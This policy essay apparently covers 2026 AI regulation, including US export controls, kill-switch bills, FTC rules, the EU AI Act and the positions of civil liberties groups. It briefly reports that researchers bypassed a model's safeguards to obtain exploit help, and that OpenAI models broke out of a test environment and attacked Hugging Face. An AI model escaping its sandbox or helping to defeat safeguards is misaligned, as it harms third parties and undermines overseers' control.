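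The government did have a security reason for the controls. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls later in June and Anthropic restored the models. The controls lasted less than three weeks.

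OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked it to start this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No law obliged OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it did, so in practice the request worked like a licensing requirement.

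In early August the White House completed the "voluntary framework" that the June order required. It kept the text secret, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treat two companies' closed models alike.

According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein, the law professor who rejects a general right to publish model weights, argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules about when to use it. He also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. So a person can reject EFF's main argument about speech and still object to what the government did.

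### EFF's response

EFF gave its fullest response on 18 June, six days after the export controls and the same day it filed another brief in the Anthropic litigation. It called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. The administration had cut back rules on even the most serious threats, such as AI-enabled attacks on government systems, yet it kept singling out one company for harsh treatment. EFF considered the supply chain designation clear retaliation. It thought the export controls might be either another punishment or a misguided attempt at security, and it mistakenly attributed them to the executive order.

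EFF mainly objected that the controls didn't fit the risk. It wrote that finding and exploiting flaws in code was "hardly a new feat for an LLM", that competitors were already catching up with Mythos, and that similar models faced only voluntary testing. Security experts had warned in an open letter that the controls kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. EFF also blamed Anthropic for some of the alarm, because the company had initially called Mythos too dangerous for public release.

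It then repeated the principle from its encryption cases that code is speech, and argued that people need access to tools like language models to express themselves. It called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", especially when the government imposes them unilaterally and without clear, fair standards.

But EFF conceded that the real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations", as long as the rules were "rational and evenhanded" and no more burdensome than necessary. Two weeks earlier, Guariglia had told Congress that limits on releases were neither appropriate nor necessary. The article leaves more room for regulation than his testimony did, but EFF didn't say which rules it would accept and didn't endorse a permit requirement.

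Later events supported parts of this argument and weakened others. Officials also got Anthropic's rival OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that the June controls were only meant to punish Anthropic, though they asked OpenAI rather than ordering it. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face during a test that, according to OpenAI, prompted them to attempt complex attacks to measure their hacking ability. EFF was right that Anthropic's models weren't unique, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss the danger as hype. If several companies have models this capable, a government could be evenhanded by restricting all of them or none.

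### A power with limits

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, draws a different conclusion from the same events. It argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the export controls, the GPT-5.6 approval and the secret framework together did. It also says that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic before agreeing to the government's request. That is plausible, although OpenAI may also have shared the government's worries about hacking.

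The think tank gives hypothetical examples of how a president could misuse such a system. Before an election, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps from a company in which the president's family had invested. They could also secretly demand changes to a model's outputs.

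Even so, it acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It recommends that Congress consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, developers could challenge a restriction in court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. These protections would also apply to restrictions on open-weight models, whatever law the government relied on.

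EFF and the Center for American Progress agree about most of what went wrong in June but differ over the remedy. The Center wants Congress to create an emergency power to stop releases, while EFF, in its article, asks for restraint and fair rules and doesn't ask for a new power. The emergency power would still be narrower than frontier model licensing, since developers could release models without asking permission first.

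### The FTC and "accurate" answers

The Federal Trade Commission came closer to regulating what models say. On 1 July it proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the commission reasoned that AI companies advertise their products as giving the best answers they can, so a company may be deceiving users if it steers a model away from a correct answer without telling them.

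In some cases this would be ordinary consumer protection. If a company promised impartial advice and secretly made its chatbot recommend a sponsor's medicine, customers would have good reason to complain. Disputed questions are harder, because somebody has to decide which answer is correct. The proposal refers directly to Trump's executive order on "woke AI", which EFF described as an attempt to make companies' models conform to the administration's ideology.

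EFF, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In their joint comment, EFF (2026), they argue that the agency would violate the First Amendment by becoming an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", and that letting companies avoid liability with a disclaimer would make this worse. They also argue that the FTC has no authority to do this or to override state AI laws, and that such vague rules invite jawboning, informal pressure backed by an implied threat.

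The comment's comparison of the policy to a prior restraint is a stretch, since a company wouldn't need the FTC's approval before releasing a model. Its argument about jawboning is stronger. A company that doesn't know which of its model's answers will get it into trouble has a reason to ask officials what they would prefer, and they can reply without issuing an order that a court could review.

The ACLU objected separately on 31 July, calling the proposal a "thinly veiled attempt" to preempt, or override, state AI regulation with federal policy (ACLU, 2026). It warned that companies could face liability for trying to comply with state anti-discrimination laws. Suppose a state required an employer to correct a hiring model that unfairly rejected disabled applicants. The FTC might treat the corrected scores as less accurate, so the developer could break federal policy by obeying state law.

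### A kill switch, an accord and a ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after the public learned of the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

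The bill would give the government a clear legal basis for an emergency order like the one in June, which is better than stretching export law to fit. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. How much room officials have for abuse depends on decisions such as whether a bypassed safeguard, like the one in Fable 5, counts as an emergency. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who could use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

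On September 29, companies signed a voluntary agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Anthropic, which the Pentagon still designates a supply chain risk, is one of the six. A company in that position may find it hard to refuse a voluntary commitment.

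The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, goes much further than licensing. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A complete ban would leave officials less room for favouritism than a licence, since they couldn't approve one company and refuse another. But they would still have to decide whether a system had a forbidden trait, and they might judge a friendly company more leniently.

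EFF, the ACLU and CDT appear to have published no position on the Kill Switch Act, the accord or the ban. The statements of support in Roll Call's report on the Kill Switch Act came from AI safety groups.

### Would a licensing law have helped?

Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that all of this happened without a licensing law. Officials used procurement rules, export controls and a request that OpenAI went along with. A well-written law could have required a published standard, written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge. The events of June are therefore mainly evidence against letting officials intervene in releases without a law that limits their discretion.

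The Pentagon case is more awkward for supporters of licensing, because Hegseth used statutes that already contained safeguards. Section 3252 required him to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. She blocked the designation within a month but took almost six months to reach a final judgment. The D.C. Circuit upheld a similar designation under a broader law, after two of its three judges questioned in May whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Officials who refused a frontier licence would usually cite national security too, so developers couldn't count on judges to look closely at the reasons.

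Making the licensing body independent, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, might help a little. But the FTC is also outside the cabinet departments, and it still based its accuracy proposal partly on the president's order about "woke AI".

Licensing would also give officials more opportunities to pressure developers. The Pentagon could cancel Anthropic's contracts, but Anthropic didn't need the Pentagon's permission to sell Claude to the public. An agency that had to approve every frontier model could threaten a developer's main business each time it wanted to release a new one. This objection applies to any licensing scheme, and a well-drafted law can weaken it but not remove it.

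A stricter deadline would weaken this objection the most. If a refusal expired after 14 days unless a court extended it, the developer in the opening example would lose about $230 million instead of $1.5 billion, provided the judge could tell a bad reason from a good one. Officials would have less leverage, though a company that expected to need another licence next year might still decide not to fight.

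## European groups and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

EFF responded to the American events of 2026 by asking the government for restraint and fair rules. European groups have mostly wanted more regulation, with duties that companies and public bodies must meet before using an AI system on anyone. In *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), its response to the first draft of the AI Act, EDRi asked that anyone planning to use a high-risk system first assess its effects on human rights, publish the assessment and consult the people the system would affect. EDRi also wanted a public register of such systems, a way to challenge them, and bans on uses such as predictive policing. Access Now and EPIC contributed to the response.

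EDRi complained that most of the draft's rules covered only a narrow set of "high risk" systems. It invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. Supporters of frontier model licensing rely on a similar idea, while EFF's test in 2025 was whether a harm is documented. A European group could therefore accept the reasoning behind frontier safety rules and still object to the choice of harms they cover. But EDRi's demands were about uses of AI, and neither EDRi nor Access Now appears to have published a position on licensing frontier models.

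### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, imposed detailed duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, and left most of the rest alone. A general-purpose AI model is hard to fit into such categories because it has no single purpose, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. ChatGPT made this problem urgent when it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

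One option was to exempt general-purpose models and regulate only the companies that turned them into hiring tools or medical devices. Researchers led by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a brief against this. They argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks, and more than 50 organisations and individuals joined them, according to MediaWell.

The best reason for covering the models is that only their developers can fix some faults. Suppose 500 companies build hiring tools on one model that rates speakers of some dialects as less intelligent. Each company would have to discover the bias for itself, and none could retrain the original model. The developer could test for the bias once and correct it for all of them. Gstrein and colleagues describe similar thinking in the European Parliament, which wanted to catch harms such as language bias early in development,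 whatever the model's final use. Several governments, including France's and Germany's, resisted this approach, and negotiators reached a compromise only on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

This case for regulating models contradicts EFF's advice to regulate uses instead, but it wasn't central to the European campaign. Staff of EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch contributed to Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint assessment of the final law. The assessment discusses police exemptions, migration and facial recognition at length. Its only comment on general-purpose models is to welcome new rules on energy use as a first step.

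### What model providers must do

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The company must do more if its model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
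|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and prevent theft | No | No | Yes |

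The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent abilities or impact.

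The AI Act's open-source exemption covers only models whose licence lets anyone use, change and share them, so open weights aren't enough if the developer restricts who may use them. It also excludes models with systemic risk, which makes more sense for safety than the White House's exemption for American open models. But the duties for models with systemic risk are harder for open developers to meet, since they can't see incidents on other people's machines.

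These rules are not a licensing system, because a developer may release a model even if the Commission never replies to its notification. The developer has to evaluate the model but doesn't need anyone to approve the results. The Commission can act later by demanding information, testing the model itself, or ordering the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

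Salvador argued that a regulator that can order recalls controls releases in practice, and a cautious company may well ask for the Commission's opinion before it launches. But officials can't gain leverage just by delaying, because the model stays on sale while they do nothing.

The amended Act comes closer to requiring a permit for some finished products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Commission responsible for checking AI systems before they go on sale if the Act requires an outside assessment and the Commission's AI Office supervises them. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessment. A company may therefore need approval to sell face recognition software in Europe, but not to release a frontier model.

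### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't explain which risks or how. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission, was meant to provide those details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The third draft, in March 2025, required signatories always to assess four risks:

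- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

It moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". Sixteen organisations and experts protested in a letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. CDT's European office, ARTICLE 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) signed it, but EDRi and Access Now did not.

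The signatories objected that developers would choose which of these harms to look for. A developer that didn't select discrimination wouldn't have to test for it, and outside evaluators would have nothing to check. The developer could also refuse to tell a company building a hiring tool anything about the model's bias. That company might still have a legal duty to prevent discrimination but lack the information to do so.

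The signatories wanted the Code to cover more risks, but didn't ask the drafters to remove loss of control. They cited an international scientific report on AI safety as evidence that biased outputs and abuse images were already well-established harms. One signatory, The Future Society, works on the risks of advanced AI. Their complaint differs from the claim that extinction is a distraction, because a developer can test a model for both bias and dangerous knowledge of biology.

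According to the letter, the drafters gave three reasons for their choice. One was to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories answered that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to cover human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. A standard copied from industry practice will usually repeat its omissions. But the drafters also needed companies to sign, and the letter's signatories suspected that this put the drafters under heavy pressure to ask for less.

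The drafters also argued that harm to people's rights arises more clearly when someone turns a model into a product. This is partly right, but the research on racial bias in GPT-4 shows that a developer can find some of the problem before then.

The drafters' remaining argument was a legal one, that the Act covers only systemic risks that come from a model's "high-impact capabilities". The Act's definition supports this reading, because it refers to risks "specific to" those capabilities, and a bias that much weaker models share may not qualify. But the definition also names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and the signatories pointed out that legislators who had negotiated the Act rejected the drafters' reading too. The drafters therefore had a reason not to treat every biased answer as a systemic risk, but a much weaker reason to make the whole subject optional.

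The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, partly addressed the signatories' concerns. A developer that signs the safety chapter must now list the possible systemic risks from its model, drawing on five types of harm that include harm to fundamental rights, and then analyse the list to decide which risks are systemic. The examples it may consider include discrimination, loss of privacy and sexual abuse material. But the same four risks are still the only ones that every developer signing the chapter must fully assess. A developer must therefore consider fundamental rights, though it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them.

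OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. EDRi reported widespread criticism that industry had too much influence on the drafting. Two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsperson that consultancies hired to help with it had a commercial interest in the AI market.

The Code matters more than its voluntary status suggests, because companies have no official technical standard to follow instead. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. A company that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply with the law, a presumption it doesn't get by following the Code.

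### Should protection depend on risk?

Daniel Leufer of Access Now and Fanny Hidvegi, who used to lead its work on AI, object to the way the whole Act grades systems by risk. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024), they contrast this approach with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which they describe as based on rights. They argue that moving away from rights undermines the Act's protection of people, and they expect other countries to copy it.

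Under the GDPR, people can ask a corner shop for the data it holds about them, just as they can ask Google. The AI Act, by contrast, gives people a right to an explanation of a decision only if it relied on a system from the high-risk list. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software may have no such right, because private renting isn't on the list. Even when a system is used in a listed area, its provider can decide that it isn't high-risk. For this reason, the groups' 2024 assessment called the classification "a self-regulatory exercise".

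The frontier rules extend this grading, mainly according to how much computation a developer used, which has little to do with who gets hurt. The systemic-risk duties don't apply to a small model, even if its error cuts off someone's benefits.

Martin Ebers, a law professor in Estonia, thinks the Act should follow risk more closely. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers 2024), a paper supported by the technology industry group CCIA Europe, treats grading rules by risk as a way to avoid over-regulation and keep the law proportionate. Ebers wasn't replying directly to Leufer and Hidvegi, but his argument is a serious answer to them. If a spam filter needed as much documentation as software that advises on prison sentences, regulators would waste most of their time on low-risk software.

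The AI Act also differs less from the GDPR than it seems to, because a law can grade risks in order to protect rights. Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, traces the appeal of risk-based duties to the debates that produced the GDPR, which requires an impact assessment only when data processing is likely to be high-risk. Vargas and De Gregorio find that European risk regulation increasingly rests on values such as fundamental rights and democracy, and less on scientific evidence.

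Leufer and Hidvegi's objection is stronger against making people's rights depend on a system's risk category than against varying companies' paperwork by category. Under the GDPR, most individual rights are the same for everyone, but companies that do riskier things have more obligations. The AI Act could do the same, for example by extending the right to an explanation without requiring every chatbot to go through a full conformity assessment. The Act's defenders can add that the GDPR still applies to AI systems that use personal data, so people affected by systems outside the high-risk categories still have some protection.

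### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, before most of its rules for high-risk systems had begun to apply. It presented the proposal, known as the AI Omnibus, as a simplification. On 15 April 2026, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and 38 other organisations asked EU lawmakers, in a letter published by EDRi (2026), to reject it.

They objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and hadn't consulted the public properly. They also opposed its plan to end registration for systems that are used in a high-risk area but whose providers have declared them not to be high-risk. Without a register, even a regulator might not know which companies had exempted themselves. Another change would make public bodies that protect fundamental rights request a company's documents through the market regulator instead of directly from the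 company. The letter made no demand about general-purpose models.

Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The governments approved it at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) acknowledges that lawmakers rejected some of the most dangerous changes. Providers must still register the systems they exempt, but the public entry no longer has to give their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. The text also keeps impact assessments on fundamental rights. It includes the change for rights bodies, though they keep any powers they have under other laws.

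The groups' biggest loss was a delay in the rules. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and education now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others, warns that the delay encourages companies to sell systems before the deadline. A company that sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the new duties. It loses the exemption if it significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason to put off improvements.

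The same analysis shows how much these groups differ from EFF on small companies. The Omnibus extends some of the Act's concessions for small businesses to firms with up to about 750 employees. EDRi and its partners object that such a firm can still build surveillance tools, so its size is a poor guide to the danger it poses. They would help small firms comply but hold them to the same level of protection. When EFF opposed licensing in 2023, it treated the burden on small developers as a reason not to require licenses at all.

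EDRi and its partners also oppose a provision that lets more companies process sensitive data, such as people's race or health, to find and correct bias. This is a harder case, because a company can't measure whether its software treats an ethnic group worse without some information about who belongs to it. The law allows this only when other data is insufficient, and requires the company to delete the sensitive data afterwards. The groups fear that companies will come to use the exception routinely.

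Lawmakers used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems designed to produce such material, and systems that can foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. The letter of March 2025 had criticised the Code for making it optional to consider these harms. The ban is binding, but it applies to finished systems, as the Code's drafters had preferred, and not to the underlying models. EDRi and its partners accepted that the harms were real but thought lawmakers had rushed the ban through the wrong procedure.

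Critics who consider the Act too strict were disappointed by the changes too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo is right that most of the Act's structure survives, but the 16-month delay matters to someone rejected for a job in 2027 by a system that hasn't been assessed.

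The Omnibus did not change the main duties for general-purpose models. It gave the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own model, including the power to inspect premises and order a recall. As a result, the Commission could already fine the developer of a frontier model in late 2026, while most of the rules on hiring software and police systems, which EDRi and Access Now had campaigned for years to get, were still a year away.

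## What rules they want instead and where they disagree

The American groups have no general law like the EU's AI Act to amend, so they have proposed narrower rules, most of which apply when someone uses AI on other people. The longest list is in the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), which the campaign group Accountable Tech wrote with EPIC and the AI Now Institute. EFF prefers fewer and lighter rules.

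### The alternatives and how each would work

A ban on a particular use is the easiest rule to state. EPIC and its partners want to ban predictive policing, emotion recognition, social scoring, face recognition in public places, and fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. The ACLU announced in September 2026 that its lawyer Chad Marlow would urge senators to ban automatic licence-plate readers, and said more than 200 cities had ended contracts for them that year. But bans can be easy to evade. An employer could get around a ban on "fully automated" hiring by having a manager approve every rejection without reading it.

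Privacy law would limit the data that AI systems can use. Under the EPIC framework, a company could collect sensitive data only if strictly necessary to provide something the customer had asked for. For example, a pharmacy app could use a prescription to supply the medicine, but not to help an employer predict who will get ill. EFF also wants a comprehensive privacy law, because the harm to privacy extends beyond AI. But it believes the First Amendment protects scraping publicly available data, so its version might let AI developers use more data.

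Proposals for anti-discrimination duties often include notice and a right of appeal. An employer would have to tell applicants that software will screen them, explain any rejection, and let them correct mistakes or ask a person to reconsider. The Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* included these protections but had no legal force. CyberScoop reported in 2023 that CDT and two other organisations had asked the White House to build the blueprint into an executive order.

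Notice helps someone challenge a mistake in their own case, but finding out that software rejects women twice as often as men requires testing it across many applicants. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with one based mainly on notice, and EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

EFF wants public notice and comment when government agencies adopt AI for decisions about people's rights or benefits. An agency would normally have to answer serious objections, because a court could set aside a decision that ignored them. In its March 2025 comments, EFF argued that this procedure would weed out bogus products and show where AI was unsuitable. It also complained that hasty government purchasing had entrenched the largest AI companies. The procedure wouldn't affect private employers or landlords.

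Independent audits could cover private companies too. The EPIC framework calls for yearly assessments of a system's effects on civil rights and privacy. Outside auditors would get full access to the system's interface and data, and the public could read the results. EPIC and its partners distrust audits by a company's own staff or by contractors it hires. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who would seem to be contractors of this kind.

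Under liability rules, courts assign responsibility after someone has been hurt. EFF would mainly penalise people who misuse AI. EPIC and its partners would also hold developers liable for neglecting their safety duties, though not for harm caused by a user's misuse. They want to stop AI companies from invoking Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

### Waivers in the Clarity Act

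In 2026 the ACLU also had to defend existing rules. Section 509 of the Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill, would let companies ask financial regulators to waive rules for "AI test projects". A lender could then test a model on real borrowers without explaining why it refused them loans or checking for discrimination.

Such a waiver, often called a regulatory sandbox, can help when a rule written for human loan officers blocks a harmless experiment. But in a 31 July letter from Americans for Financial Reform (2026), 78 organisations, including the ACLU and CDT, objected that almost any company using AI could apply and that the waivers could cover civil rights law. They added that banks already use AI under existing law. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the provision another attempt to override state AI laws.

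On 15 September, the day of a Senate vote on the bill, the ACLU's Jina John said companies had "plenty of freedom to do basic research on AI" but shouldn't treat Americans as guinea pigs. John added that Congress shouldn't endanger people's rights for AI experiments "at the very moment that AI leaders are warning of catastrophic risks". In 2023, EPIC and its partners had similarly cited the industry's warnings as a reason not to trust companies to regulate themselves. Both organisations could make this argument without believing the warnings, and John didn't ask for limits on building models.

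The motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). The ACLU deserves little credit for this, since CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) attributes the result to concerns about the cryptocurrency bill as a whole. The bill was still pending in October.

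### The fight over state laws

Most of the American rules these groups defend are state laws, which Congress can preempt. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025).

On 22 May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Leadership Conference and more than 50 other organisations asked the Senate to remove the moratorium "no matter how it appears". A later version required states to accept the moratorium to get certain federal broadband funding. The ACLU objected that states would have to choose between regulating AI and connecting people to the internet, and noted that 17 governors also opposed the moratorium. The Senate removed it at the start of July, and Trump signed the bill without it (Demand Progress,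 *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025).

Supporters of preemption argue that developers can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. EFF similarly argues that complicated rules burden small developers, so civil liberties groups can't simply dismiss this argument. Their best answer is that the moratorium would have removed state protections when Congress had no national standard ready to replace them.

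By November, Republicans were trying again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). More than 250 organisations opposed adding a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress*.

On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous", with exceptions to the order for areas such as child safety and states' own use of AI. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right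 that an order can't repeal a state law, but it can make one expensive to keep through lawsuits and lost funding.

Colorado may be an example. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled, though the lawsuits may not have caused the change.

By late 2026 the dispute had moved back to Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in those three areas and would override California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws and regulate companies that use AI, so a state law on hiring software would probably survive.

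The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep stronger laws but not weaker ones. If the federal law required a report within ten days of an incident, a state could require one within three days under a floor, but not under the July version. It is less clear whether a state could require faster reports from fewer companies, because someone would have to decide whether that law was stronger overall.

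*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the July bill, raises the further concern that a court could strike down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps for compelling speech, while leaving the ban on state rules in force. States would then have given up their laws without getting the federal disclosures in return.

### Where six groups stand

In the table, "frontier transparency" means disclosure about the most capable models, and "pre-release testing" means a duty to test models before release. "No statement found" does not mean that a group is neutral or opposed.

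| Group | Use bans | Mandatory audits | Frontier transparency | Pre-release testing | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | For: ACLU on licence-plate readers, September 2026 | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| EFF | For: Guariglia on AI for mass surveillance, June 2026 | No statement found | For, without undue burdens on small developers: EFF, March 2025 | Opposed SB 1047, which included it: EFF's legislative review, October 2024 | Against: EFF, July 2023; Guariglia, June 2026 |
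| Access Now | For: open letter on biometric surveillance, June 2021 | For risky systems: Toronto Declaration, May 2018 | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| EDRi | For: response to the draft AI Act, 2021 | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| CDT | No statement found | No statement found | Wants the government to publish its review rules: ARI letter, September 2026 | Wants tests to cover discrimination: European office's letter, March 2025 | No statement found |
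| EPIC | For: Accountable Tech framework, August 2023 | For: same framework, August 2023 | For: same framework, August 2023 | For: same framework, August 2023 | Wants approval before deployment, but "not necessarily" an "FDA for AI": same framework, August 2023 |

The sharpest disagreement is between EFF and EPIC. EFF thinks regulators should focus on how people use a general-purpose tool. EPIC and its partners would make companies prove at every stage that their systems, including large general-purpose models, aren't harmful. They describe at length how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and mention "approval" by regulators who could first demand more tests or changes to the system.

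EPIC's framework would amount to licensing, even if EPIC didn't call it that, if a company had to wait until the regulator answered. But the framework sets no procedure or deadline, so it may be better read as support for strict checks before deployment than as a finished licensing proposal. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with Guariglia's request that companies remain free to release models without permission.

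EFF and EPIC also propose different remedies for the power of the largest companies. EFF wants to avoid rules that small developers can't afford. EPIC and its partners would bar the dominant cloud providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from owning large commercial AI businesses. A ban would address the problem more directly than exempting start-ups, but it would be much harder to get through Congress.

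### A biased hiring tool and a break-in during a test

Two cases show what use-based regulation can and can't do. In the first, an employer buys software that unfairly rejects disabled applicants. In the second, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not yet released the models.

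| Rule | Biased hiring tool | Break-in during an internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Before use, if hiring is fully automated | Doesn't apply |
| Privacy law | Before and during use, by limiting data | Only if the model obtains personal data |
| Notice and appeal | When the employer screens or rejects someone | Doesn't apply |
| Public comment | Before purchase, if the employer is a public agency | Doesn't apply |
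| Independent audit | Before use or every year | Only if auditors check the developer's internal tests |
| Liability | After an unfair rejection | After the damage |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Doesn't address hiring | Safety plan beforehand, report afterwards |

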